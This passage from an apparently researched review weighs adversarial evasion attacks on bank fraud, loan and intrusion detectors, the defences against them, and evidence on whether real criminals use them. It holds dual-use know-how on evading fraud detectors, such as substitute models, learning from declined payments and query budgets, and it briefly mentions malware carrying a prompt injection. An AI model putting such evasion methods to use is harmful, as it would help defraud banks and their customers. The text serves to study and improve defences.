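Full knowledge also didn't always increase the amount stolen. Against the random forest, attackers with old data stole €8.1 million in this scenario and attackers with full knowledge stole €7.7 million. The less informed attackers submitted more than twice as many transfers, and the detector caught some of them. In practice, they would probably have stolen less than €8.1 million, because a bank would normally block an account after catching a fraud on it, but the calculation still includes other transfers that passed on that account.

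An attack with more transfers is also more likely to be detected, even when most of the individual transfers pass. When the attacker instead planned 20 transfers of €2,500, about 12 per victim passed the substitute model. The random forest missed 63% of these, but it caught at least one transfer in 93% of the attacks.

Carminati and colleagues summarise the evasion rate as 60% to 100%, but several of their results are lower, down to 45% for many small transfers against the active learning detector. They also note that both datasets came from the same bank, so the study doesn't show how well a substitute trained on one bank's customers would work against another bank.

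### A test on a production system

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) report a rare result from a system in use. They first developed their attacks on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications with 13 categorical and 7 numerical features. They treated the rejected applications as fraud and trained an XGBoost classifier.

Cartella and colleagues adapted three attacks that query a model repeatedly without using its gradients. None of the attacks worked in their original form, because they stopped as soon as the predicted risk fell below 0.5, while the classifier rejected any application with a risk above 0.192. Once the researchers gave the attacks the real threshold, all three succeeded on all 82 applications. The attacks still succeeded when the researchers corrected invalid values after every step and prevented changes to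 the applicant's age, credit history, personal status and guarantors.

Some of these attacks changed a single category. In one example, changing the status of the applicant's current account lowered the predicted risk from 0.275 to 0.127, which was enough for approval. But the classifier was crude. At this threshold, it rejected about 193 of the 300 test applicants, and fewer than half of those were bad risks. The attacker could also query it freely, and the paper doesn't report how many queries the attacks needed.

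Cartella and colleagues then repeated the process on an undisclosed production system, submitting 44 frauds they had modified using a substitute model. The production system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original transaction, but automatically accepted only six (13.6%).

The fall from 100% to 13.6% doesn't measure the effect of secrecy alone, because the data, the model and the fields also changed between the two experiments. The 13.6% comes from only 44 attempts, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 27%. The paper also doesn't report whether the system would have stopped all 44 original transactions.

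The 35 lower scores suggest that the substitute usually led to the right kind of changes, but that the changes were too small. Cartella and colleagues propose aiming for a lower score on the substitute to leave a margin for error. This would probably improve transfer but require larger changes. They assume that the attacker has the training data, so 13.6% is not a good estimate for a fraudster who starts without any data. Even a rate that low might be profitable for a criminal with many stolen cards.

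### Querying a fraud detector

In 2026, Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack, which uses a model's scores but not its gradients, on four financial datasets. The type of model that looked most robust depended on whether they counted invalid records. For this attack, they applied the validity rules only after it had finished, which can understate the threat, as it can for intrusion detectors.

In their white-box tests on the loan dataset LCLD, removing invalid records at the end left an average of only 3.7 records that were both valid and misclassified. Building the validity rules and the limits on what an applicant can change into the attack raised that average to 2,832.3. A black-box attack designed the same way might also do much better than the one they tried, but they didn't test one.

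Square Attack needs a numerical score for every candidate, but a fraudster usually learns only whether a payment went through. Lunghi and colleagues designed FRAUD-RLA, described earlier, for this situation. It needs no training data and learns from accepted and blocked payments through reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices according to the rewards it receives.

The FRAUD-RLA paper compares its attack with mimicry, which starts with 1,000 genuine payments, copies their statistical pattern and doesn't learn from failures. On simulated data where the attacker controlled every feature, including the aggregates, mimicry got past a random forest about 85% of the time from the first attempt. FRAUD-RLA succeeded only 15% of the time over its first 300 attempts. It averaged 75% over 4,000 attempts, which implies about 88% over the last 3,000.

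Mimicry's advantage disappears when the attacker can't control the aggregates. It then got past the neural network about 33% of the time, while FRAUD-RLA averaged 80% over its first 300 attempts. A payment that looks ordinary on its own may not fit the card's history, whereas FRAUD-RLA had found choices that worked with most histories. The two methods did about equally badly against the random forest.

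Results for random forests were less reassuring on real card payments. Using a public dataset of European payments from 2013, Lunghi and colleagues hid half the features from the attacker and prevented it from changing another quarter. FRAUD-RLA still averaged a 46% success rate over the first 300 attempts and 64% over 4,000. But to protect privacy, the dataset's publishers had replaced nearly all the original fields with mathematical mixtures of them. A fraudster can't set these mixtures directly, and the experimenters chose at random which ones the attacker controlled. The result shows that the method can learn from limited feedback, but not that a fraudster could make the payments it generated.

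An attacker would probably learn more slowly with categorical fields, which FRAUD-RLA doesn't handle. If a payment of €80 succeeds, €85 is a reasonable next try, but success with one merchant code is little help in predicting the result for the next code on the list. The attacker would have to try many codes separately or group them using outside knowledge, such as which shops sell similar goods.

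Time may limit the attacker as much as the number of cards. At 20 attempts a day, 4,000 attempts would take 200 days. Lunghi and colleagues note that banks update their models as payment patterns change, so a pattern that worked at first may fail before the fraudster has finished learning. Updates would matter less to a group that makes thousands of attempts a day, but a sudden increase in similar declined payments could alert the bank.

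## Whether defences work on categorical records

A bank that can't stop fraudsters from learning about its detector can try to make the detector harder to fool. Several methods do this to some degree, so the dispute is mostly about how many extra missed attacks and false alarms they cause.

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked records with their correct labels. An invented example shows why this can lower accuracy on ordinary payments. Suppose 80% of frauds and 40% of honest payments come from Android phones, and a detector flags every payment from an Android phone. On equal numbers of frauds and honest payments, it is right 70% of the time. If every fraudster switches to an iPhone, it catches no fraud and is right only 30% of the time. A detector that ignored the phone and used the card's history might be right 65% of the time, whatever phone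 the fraudster used. Adversarial training pushes a model towards the card's history, which in this example lowers accuracy by 5 points on ordinary payments and raises it by 35 points under attack.

### Training against PCAA

Xu and colleagues turned PCAA, their attack that searches over probabilities, into a defence called PADVT (probabilistic adversarial training). It looks for the model parameters, θ, that solve

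min over θ of max over π of { E[L(f(x′; θ), y)] − λ · max(0, D(π) − ζ) },

where D(π) is the cross-entropy sum that stands in for the number of changed features, ζ is its limit, and λ sets the penalty for exceeding the limit. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging distribution of records. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding parameters that keep the loss low even then. Training alternates between the two:

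1. Run PCAA on a batch of training records, using the model as it currently stands.
2. Draw several attacked records from each resulting distribution.
3. Adjust the model to lower its average loss on these records.
4. Raise λ if the attacks changed too much, or lower it if they stayed within the limit.

The attacks have to be new in every round, because a change that fooled the model earlier may no longer work.

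Xu and colleagues tested PADVT only on text. For a network that classifies news articles from their characters, PADVT reduced the error rate under PCAA from 80.8% to 49.5% but raised the error rate on unaltered articles from 8.7% to 14.6%. The results were better on film reviews, where attacks could only replace words with synonyms. An LSTM's error rate under PCAA fell from 92.3% to 33.9%, while its error rate on unaltered reviews rose from 15.5% to 18.6%.

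Another attack on the models defended with PADVT, a search that uses no gradients, produced an error rate of 50.7% on the news articles, close to PCAA's 49.5%. This suggests that PADVT does more than disrupt the attack used in its training. An older defence, which trains on small shifts in word embeddings, did much worse on the film reviews, with an error rate of 78.6% under PCAA. This may be because training on small shifts doesn't prepare a model for the larger jump of a changed category.

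Xu and colleagues left out the IPS intrusion logs, saying there were too few samples. They gave the same reason for leaving out a set of gene sequences, although their paper lists 3,190 of them. The reason isn't convincing for IPS, since the original data were enough to train an accurate LSTM. PADVT might do worse on IPS than on text, because an attacker can replace each event with any of 1,102 others but can replace a word with only a few synonyms.

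### Passing robustness to tree models

PADVT needs a model with gradients, which the decision trees used in many fraud detectors don't have. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) train a neural network to produce embeddings that make a tree model harder to attack. As in the earlier cost study by Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, every change of category has a price and the attacker has a limited budget.

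Their training attack, Cat-PGD, lets a field hold a mixture of categories and charges for each part of it. If a new card costs $20, moving half of the field's weight to the new card costs $10. Nobody can buy half a card, so the training also prepares the network for some impossible attacks, but it doesn't exclude any real attack within the limit. The full method works as follows:

1. Train the later layers of the network on ordinary records, keeping the embeddings fixed.
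2. Keep those layers fixed, attack the records with Cat-PGD, and adjust the embeddings to lower the loss. Alternate between these two steps.
3. Within each field, merge embeddings that are close together into their average.
4. Train a tree model in the usual way on the merged embeddings.

Merging is necessary because a tree can split two vectors however close they are. Once two cheap email domains share a vector, the tree can't separate them, so a fraudster gains nothing by switching between them. A domain that costs $50, or that new customers can't get at all, can keep its own vector and still help identify honest buyers. On BAF, a public dataset of credit applications, one tree model had 48.3% accuracy under attack when it used embeddings without merging. Merging raised this to as much as 70.9%, but merging random embeddings didn't help.

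The table shows accuracy without and with an attack, on data with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest records. LightGBM is a type of boosted-tree model.

| Data and spending limit | Model | Standard training | Robust embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS payments, $10 | LightGBM | 81.2 → 53.9 | 79.3 → 78.5 |
| IEEE-CIS payments, $10 | Random forest | 83.6 → 48.0 | 81.0 → 81.0 |
| BAF applications, $1 | LightGBM | 74.1 → 49.2 | 68.1 → 67.5 |
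| BAF applications, $1 | Random forest | 72.3 → 42.8 | 65.8 → 65.8 |
| Simulated card payments, $100 | LightGBM | 83.1 → 69.9 | 79.6 → 72.5 |
| Simulated card payments, $100 | Random forest | 78.0 → 55.2 | 73.4 → 66.7 |

The defence improves overall accuracy only if enough fraudsters attack in this way. On IEEE-CIS, the robust embeddings lower LightGBM's accuracy by 1.9 points if nobody attacks and raise it by 24.6 if every fraudster does, so they improve overall accuracy once about 7% of frauds involve such an attack. The break-even share is about 25% on BAF and 57% on the simulated payments. The loss of accuracy without attacks also depends on the network that supplies the embeddings. For LightGBM on BAF, a newer network reduced this loss from 6.0 points to 2.7, with no further loss under attack.

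These figures give a percentage point of missed fraud the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. A bank handles far more legitimate payments than fraudulent ones, so wrongly flagging another 1% of legitimate payments could be very expensive. Kireev and colleagues don't report how much of the lost accuracy comes from each type of error, and they acknowledge that even a small drop in accuracy may cost some businesses more than the attacks would.

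Kireev and colleagues ran a graph search on the finished tree models, so the attack could adapt to the defence. On IEEE-CIS, the attacker could change only three fields, which leaves little room for the search to have missed an attack. However, the defence depends on the assumed prices of changing those fields, and they didn't test what happens when these prices are wrong. If stolen cards became much cheaper, a detector trained against an attacker with a $10 budget might still rely on the card type.

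### Recomputing aggregates during training

The robust embeddings treat each field separately, but changing a payment's amount or time also changes its aggregate features. At a workshop in August 2023, Melo and colleagues from the fraud detection company Feedzai presented a method that includes these side effects in adversarial training.

The training starts with an ordinary detector built from boosted trees. In each round, a search changes the raw fields of some fraudulent payments to lower their risk scores, then updates the aggregates before the detector scores the result. If the search changes an amount, it can update the card's totals exactly. Moving a payment in time makes the update harder, because the aggregates then cover different payments. Melo and colleagues estimate a card's new aggregates with a separate model, and look up a large merchant's average total for the new time. The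 detector then trains further on the altered frauds, and the process repeats until its performance under attack stops improving.

The tests measured performance at false alarm rates of up to 1%, which reflects how a bank works better than accuracy on balanced data does. A moderate attack reduced the ordinary detector's performance by about 30%, and the strongest attacks reduced it to the level of guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but reduced performance on unaltered payments by between 4% and 7%.

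The ordinary detector caught 58% of frauds at a 1% false alarm rate. If that share fell by the same 4% to 7%, the retrained detector would miss roughly 230 to 410 more of every 10,000 frauds. This conversion is rough because the measured loss is an average over false alarm rates up to 1%, but it is still a useful guide. A bank that rarely faces these attacks might not want to miss that many more frauds in exchange for the defence.

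Melo and colleagues ran new attacks on each retrained model, using its scores, so the tests took the defence into account. They did not test attacks with full access to the model, which they left for later work. The attacks in training and testing used the same list of possible changes, and apparently the same estimates of the aggregates. A fraudster who found a different change, or whose payments affected the aggregates in a way the estimates missed, might succeed more often. Melo and colleagues suggest testing the method on data from a period when fraudsters changed their behaviour, which would be much more convincing.

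### Benchmarks of robust models

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared more than 200 models on five datasets, including CTU-13 botnet traffic and LCLD loans. It tested every model against CAA, the search that Simonetto and colleagues had designed to obey rules between fields. The table shows the percentage of botnet records and bad loans that five neural networks identified with standard training and with adversarial training.

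| Network | Botnet, no attack | Botnet, attacked | Loans, no attack | Loans, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 → 95.3 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 69.5 → 73.9 | 7.9 → 70.3 |
| RLN | 97.8 → 97.3 | 94.1 → 97.1 | 68.3 → 69.5 | 0.0 → 63.0 |
| VIME | 95.1 → 95.1 | 40.8 → 94.0 | 67.0 → 65.5 | 2.4 → 10.4 |
| STG | 95.3 → 95.1 | 95.3 → 95.1 | 66.4 → 15.6 | 53.6 → 12.1 |
| TabNet | 96.0 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 67.4 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.0 |

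Adversarial training worked very well for some networks and ruined others. TabNet stopped identifying bad loans, and STG, which had been the most robust network on the loans before adversarial training, became nearly useless. A defender would notice these failures before using the model, but they show that adversarial training isn't reliable.

The table also doesn't show how adversarial training affects false alarms, because it includes only botnet records and bad loans. TabTransformer seems to identify more bad loans after adversarial training, but it could do that by rejecting more applicants of every kind.

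Adding synthetic records to the training data often made models more robust. Cutmix, one simple method, creates a new record by combining about half the values from one real record with the rest from another of the same class. Simonetto and colleagues found that combining adversarial training with some form of synthetic data gave the most robust model in 16 of 20 comparisons, although no single form was always best.

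These results are weak evidence about categorical changes. The CTU-13 fields are numerical, and the standard attack on every dataset could move a record by at most 0.5, which is less than the distance of √2 between two one-hot categories. If the benchmark measures distance on the one-hot columns of the loan data, the standard attack can't change any category, so a model can score well even if it can't withstand such a change.

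### Models that learn from examples in context

A tabular foundation model is trained on a huge number of synthetic tables. It can then classify a new record by reading a set of labelled examples, called the context, without further training. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues tested two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025). On the loan data, TabPFNv2 identified 59.7% of bad loans without an attack and 9.0% under CAA, and TabICL did about as badly.

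One defence changes the labelled examples a model receives as context, without changing the model's parameters. It splits the examples into five parts, attacks one part while the other four serve as context, and puts the attacked records back with their correct labels. It repeats this for each part, in up to 20 passes. With the resulting context, TabPFNv2 identified 41.2% of bad loans under attack. With its parameters retrained on attacked records instead, it identified only 12.0%.

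The defence modestly increased false alarms. On the loan data, TabPFNv2's results work out to about 80 more false alarms per 10,000 applications, with slightly more bad loans identified. On a balanced set of phishing and legitimate web addresses, false alarms rose from about 200 to 280 per 10,000, and the model missed about 30 more phishing addresses.

The attack used to build the context greatly affected the results. When Djilani and colleagues used CAPGD, the weaker gradient attack, TabPFNv2 identified 94.7% of phishing addresses attacked with CAPGD but only 25.9% of those attacked with CAA. Testing only with CAPGD would have made the defence look almost fully effective.

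In all of these tests, the attacker had access to the model and its context, including the altered examples. The tests used the same distance limit as *TabularBench*, so the same doubt about categorical changes applies. An adversarially trained TabTransformer did considerably better on the loans, identifying 69.9% under attack, so foundation models don't yet seem to be the safer choice.

### Dropping fields, hiding scores and combining models

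Dropping a field and any aggregates computed from it is a complete defence against changes to that field, because the changes no longer affect anything the detector reads. This holds even if the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. Simonetto and colleagues describe adversarial training as the only reliable type of defence, because attackers who knew about other defences have beaten them, but this is too sweeping for tabular data.

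Much of the robust embeddings' benefit may come from dropping fields. The random forest on IEEE-CIS had the same accuracy with and without the attack, as it would if it had never used the device or the cheap email domains. Kireev and colleagues compared their method with other kinds of robust training, but not with a forest trained without these fields. That comparison would be easy to run and would show how much the more complicated method adds.

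Dropping a field hurts a detector less when the other fields carry the same information. Melo and colleagues removed the aggregates they couldn't estimate well and found no significant drop in the detector's performance, but they had about 250 engineered features, many of which probably overlapped. An intrusion detector might lose more, since elShehaby and Matrawy placed more than a third of the fields from two network datasets in their most changeable class.

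Hiding a detector's scores doesn't reduce its accuracy, but it may not give much protection. Melo and colleagues compared three searches that used scores with a random search that used only whether a payment passed. One of the three beat the random search at nearly every cost limit, but the other two mostly did no better. However, the random search relied on its 500 attempts at each payment.

Limiting queries is therefore more promising. The genetic search in CAA normally runs for 100 rounds with 100 new candidates in each, or about 10,000 per record, which is far more than a bank would let anyone submit. Djilani and colleagues found that extending the search from 50 rounds to 200 more than halved the share of phishing addresses that the foundation models identified, but made no meaningful difference on the loans. A limit does nothing against someone who prepares the attack on a substitute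 model, as in the bank transfer experiments by Carminati and colleagues. It would also block some honest customers who retry a declined payment, and these studies don't estimate how many.

Combining several models helps if an attack on one of them fails against the others, but a defender can't assume that models with different designs have different weaknesses. In Djilani and colleagues' transfer tests on the loans, a random forest identified only 6.5% of bad loans under attacks prepared on VIME, XGBoost 10.2% and TabPFNv2 9.9%, so a majority vote among those three would usually have failed too. STG still identified 62.1%. The same kind of attack was less effective on the phishing addresses, where the first three models identified between 73% and 90%.

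The rule for combining detectors affects both how hard they are to evade and how many honest payments they block. If a bank blocks a payment when either of two detectors flags it, a fraudster has to get past both, but two detectors with false alarm rates of 1% each can block up to 2% of honest payments. If the bank blocks a payment only when both detectors flag it, false alarms fall, but a fraudster has to fool only one.

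### Guarantees against any change

A certified defence has a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the label. The proof covers attackers who know everything about the defence, and attacks not yet invented. For short records, a defender can get this proof by trying every combination of categories, of which an NSL-KDD connection has 2,310. Longer records have too many combinations to try, so they need another method.

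Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide most of a record at random, classify what remains, and repeat this many times. The final label is the one with the most votes. A changed feature can affect only the votes in which it was visible. If each vote uses k of n features and the attacker changes r of them, the share of votes that the attacker can affect is

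1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

The label is safe if its share of the votes exceeds one half by more than this amount. For an IPS sequence of 20 events, the winning label would need more than the following share:

| Events visible in each vote | One change | Two changes | Five changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 94.7% | Impossible |
| 2 | 60% | 69.5% | 94.7% |
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 75% |

To guarantee a label against five changes, the detector would have to classify each sequence from one or two events at a time. It would then lose most of the information in the order of events, which is a large part of what an LSTM uses. The IPS classifier that Bao and colleagues attacked also relied heavily on one event. If each vote used five events, that event would appear in only a quarter of the votes, so even a guarantee against one change might be hard to get.

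Images are easier to defend than categorical records because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. Levine and Feizi's method, which hides features, guarantees the label of a typical handwritten digit against changes to 8 pixels, compared with 4 for a concurrent method that replaces features at random.

Random replacement also works for fields with many categories. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) shows that the main calculation doesn't grow with the number of categories. If every value has the same chance of replacement, calculating a guarantee against five changes involves 11 cases, whether a field has three categories or 1,103. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), an exhaustive search on black-and-white digits showed that the guarantee for one changed pixel was reasonably close to the best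 possible.

These guarantees cover a set number of changed features, which makes them a poor match for payments. In the earlier example, a single extra payment changed the count, total, average and largest amount, so a guarantee against three changes wouldn't cover it. A defender could apply the guarantee to the raw fields instead, but would then have to recompute the aggregates for every vote.

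## Whether real attackers use these methods

A defence that adds false alarms every day is worth using only if someone attempts the attack it stops. Robust embeddings, for example, improve overall accuracy only if enough frauds involve such an attack, so a bank needs a rough estimate of that share. Fraudsters and intruders certainly adapt to detectors. The dispute is over whether they search for weaknesses as researchers do or get through by simpler means.

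### Optimised attacks and ordinary adaptation

A fraudster with a batch of stolen cards may not know which still work, and can try small payments until one passes. These payments test the cards more than the detector. In an optimised attack, the fraudster starts with a particular fraud and uses a substitute model or the detector's responses to choose which fields to change.

Some behaviour falls between the two. Suppose a fraudster tries 500 cards, ten payments pass, and eight of those are at the same kind of shop, so the fraudster uses that kind of shop for the next 500 cards. This choice depends on feedback from the detector but requires no algorithm. FRAUD-RLA, the attack that learns from accepted and blocked payments, automates much the same process.

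Even good evidence that criminals never compute gradients would not rule out their use of these methods, because some of the methods don't need gradients. FSGS and FEAT-B search systematically using only scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best, which is the same kind of search without the gradient.

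### Evidence from a commercial phishing detector

The best-known study of actual attackers is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta and the security company Norton. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In slides for a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples.

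The researchers then examined the records of a commercial detector that uses several image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages aimed at the 40 most targeted domains and sent 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these cases to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest were unlike the training data for other reasons, such as a company having a new logo.

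The 100 suspicious pages used simple tricks. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23), cropping (20) and leaving out the company's name (16). Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading text in images. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers are unlikely to have used gradient computations to make these pages.

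This is good evidence that simple tricks can confuse a modern detector, but the sample was limited to pages that left the detector uncertain. A page that made it confidently wrong would not have reached the analysts. Optimised attacks can aim for such confident errors, as some did in the 2018 experiment on Twitter accounts. The study also concerns images rather than categorical records. A phisher can see whether a blurred logo is still recognisable, but a fraudster has no similar way to judge which merchant code will look harmless.

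### Why simple methods may be enough

In a public discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious common trace, rather than computing an adversarial example. He also asked why a defender should prioritize this threat when many attacks that are more common already get past detectors.

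Random changes can greatly reduce detection without any optimisation. In *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, a systematic review of 61 studies, Alatwi and Morisset (2021) describe an experiment on the CTU-13 botnet data that added random amounts to the duration, bytes and packets of each connection. Three detectors identified between 93% and 97% of the malicious traffic before the attack, and only about a third afterwards.

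A 2021 competition shows how attackers choose between expertise and automation. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors, which returned a score for every page submitted. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector:

| Final rank | Queries | What is known of the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two people with expert knowledge, finishing on day 42 |
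| 2 | 343 | Not described |
| 3 | 608 | One person with expert knowledge, finishing on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The winners had planned to build a copy of the detectors, but this would have taken many queries. The ranking rewarded low query counts, so they changed their approach when they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred. They preferred expertise partly because of the rules. A fraudster who loses a card with each failed attempt has a similar reason to limit queries. Someone who has bought a copy of the detector can query it freely, and may find an automated search cheaper than an expert's time.

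Apruzzese and colleagues use the competition to criticise query counts as a measure of effort, since the team with the fewest queries took the longest. But the winners had waited to see how others did, so their 42 days overstate the work involved.

### What incident collections contain

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS held 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), and 42 in November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*.

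An early version of this catalogue, *Case Studies Page*, describes its entries as real-world attacks on production systems, but the attackers range from average users to security researchers and red teams, which test a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. For example, a red team evaded a Microsoft Azure service by combining adversarial examples with ordinary intrusion steps. The list also includes evasions of Proofpoint's email filter and Cylance's malware detector. Such cases are stronger evidence than attacks on laboratory models because they show that skilled people can evade commercial products, but they don't show that criminals do so.

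MITRE ATLAS (*Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*) now grades each technique by the evidence for it, as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized". "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research. ATLAS grades obtaining existing software for attacks on AI as "realized", but this is not clear evidence that criminals already use researchers' tools. The entry also covers tools that nobody designed for attacking AI, and the grade may rest on those. In addition, the entry concerns obtaining the software, not using it successfully against a bank.

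Some cases did involve real criminals. MITRE reports losses of over $77 million from an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority. This is probably the case that the early list calls a "camera hijack attack". If so, the criminals replaced what the camera sent to the system rather than searching for a small change to a record. PromptRiskDB, a database of threats to AI systems, includes a malware prototype that Check Point Research found in the wild in June 2025. It contained a prompt injection, which is text meant to instruct a language model. Someone outside a laboratory was evidently thinking about AI-based analysis, but prompt injection doesn't apply to a detector that reads only protocols and merchant codes, because those fields don't contain written instructions.

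Official categories classify attacks that someone has already found, so they don't show how common attacks on these detectors are. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks on machine learning into evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse, according to Vectra AI's summary. MITRE D3FEND's *Evade AI Model* lists malware detection and network scanning as possible targets of evasion.

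### What banks report

In *Fight Fraud with Threat-Informed Defense*, Sundar (2025) wrote that nobody had produced a comprehensive list of financial fraud techniques, and that cybersecurity and fraud teams therefore struggled to connect what each saw. MITRE published such a list in April 2026. Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), who describe it in *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)*, based it on real incidents with help from banks including Citigroup, JPMorganChase and Lloyds.

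In a foreword, Dan Stiving, a head of cybercrime and fraud intelligence, writes that criminals work together to probe banks' defences and expand an attack as soon as they find an opening, and that an isolated problem can become serious within hours. His account supports the assumption that fraudsters learn from feedback and share what they learn. It doesn't show whether they are probing a classifier, a fixed rule or a careless procedure for resetting passwords. Stiving particularly emphasises the gaps that arise when one team hands a case to another.

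The framework would probably also miss evasions that nobody noticed, because one of its design principles is that the bank must be able to see a technique's effects during the incident. This makes the list useful to analysts, but a bank may see only that a fraudulent payment passed, not that the fraudster had chosen the device and merchant code to lower the payment's score.

### What surrounds a deployed detector

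In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker faces a single classifier. A deployed classifier is part of a larger system, and the other parts change what an attacker can learn from each attempt.

| Part of the system | What it does | Effect on the attacker's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Stop known attacks, sometimes before the classifier reads them | A refusal may have nothing to do with the classifier |
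| Limits on repeated attempts | Slow down or block automated trials | Each day brings fewer answers |
| Human analysts | Review alerts and uncertain cases | The result comes late and may vary between analysts |
| Account and card blocks | Cut off a suspected attacker | One failure ends the experiment on that account |
| Delayed labels | Tell the bank about a fraud when the customer complains | A method may stop working weeks later for no visible reason |

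Suppose a fraudster changes the device on a payment and the bank declines the payment. The new device may have looked suspicious, or the payment may have broken a rule against three attempts in an hour. A search that treats both kinds of decline the same way may discard a useful change. An approval can mislead too, because a bank can let a payment through and investigate it afterwards.

Delayed labels also hurt the bank. If a cardholder takes four weeks to report a fraud, the bank has up to four weeks of similar payments that it hasn't yet recognised as fraud. It can't use them to retrain the detector until the complaints arrive, so a successful method may keep working even if retraining itself is fast.

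Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's four-layer defence against spam as an example of such a system. The first layer looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth, the layer researchers usually attack, judges the content itself. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may be allowed fewer actions. The system may ban the user, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait, and it can respond differently to the same input.

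Payment systems give an attacker much clearer feedback than intrusion detectors do. A shop has to know at once whether a payment went through, whereas an intrusion detector's alerts normally go only to an administrator. Alatwi and Morisset note that an intruder who limits queries to avoid detection may need days or weeks. Yet 60% of the studies in their review assume that the attacker has complete knowledge of the detector, which Alatwi and Morisset consider unfeasible in practice. Apruzzese and colleagues pointed out in their 2021 paper on attackers' power that even the defender may lack this knowledge, since a company that buys a detector may know nothing about the model inside.

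A complicated system isn't necessarily hard to evade. The commercial phishing detector also had several parts, and blurred logos still caused it to make errors. If a simple trick gets past every part, an attacker who can't learn which one is responsible for a refusal may not need to know.

### What public datasets leave out

Researchers rarely have access to systems like these. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% included experiments on real systems, and only 5% concerned malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues observe in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are parts of larger systems.

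NSL-KDD was the most common dataset in Alatwi and Morisset's review, used in 27% of the studies. They call it outdated and unrepresentative of today's networks. Its harmless traffic lacks most of what a modern network carries, so a detector trained on it learns an inaccurate model of normal traffic. Its intrusions are also old, and many modern systems would recognise them by fixed signatures. Network systems often send traffic that matches a known signature down a separate path with no machine learning, so a disguised record that fools a classifier in the laboratory might never reach one in practice. Newer data would make the harmless traffic more realistic, but the experiment would also need to include the signatures to test whether a disguised record would reach the classifier.

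The European card dataset that Lunghi and colleagues used is anonymised by mixing the original fields together, so a researcher can't realistically estimate how much money or effort an attacker would need to change them, or recompute the aggregates after a change. The bank that supplied the data could do both, because it has the original records.

The labels can also be wrong. If a fraud went unnoticed, the dataset records it as an honest payment. A detector that accepts it is then scored as correct, so the successful evasions that matter most may count in the detector's favour.

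These gaps can make laboratory attacks look either stronger or weaker than they would be against a deployed detector. A deployed detector may have better data and more fields than a public benchmark, but it may also be an old model that nobody has tested against any attack. An owner can't tell from a success rate on NSL-KDD or the European card data which description better fits their own detector.

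### How much missing reports prove

The shortage of reported incidents is weak evidence that these attacks are rare. A report requires the victim to notice the evasion, work out how it happened and decide to publish it. A successful evasion by definition raises no alarm, and banks and security companies have obvious reasons not to disclose that someone evaded their detector.

Suppose each successful evasion has a 1% chance of ending in a public report. After 100 evasions, there would be a 37% chance of no reports. After 1,000, that chance would be about 1 in 23,000. The shortage of reports would then be good evidence against widespread use, but not against occasional use. If the chance of a report were only 0.01%, there would be a 90% chance of no reports even after 1,000 evasions. Nobody knows the real figure, but it is probably low, because many organisations aren't looking for these attacks.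 Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which many developers admitted they had never thought about securing their models.

The search of the AI Incident Database is even weaker evidence, because it used two technical phrases and a journalist describing a bank fraud might not use either.

Identifying an attacker's method is hard even when the victim has the evidence. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain how the attackers made the 100 phishing pages, and that only the attackers could settle it. Their paper is titled "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", but in their slides they write of this claim, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

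Later work has often repeated the claim, which may well be right, without adding evidence beyond the original search. elShehaby and Matrawy cite it in their review of network attacks, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites it to argue that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit.

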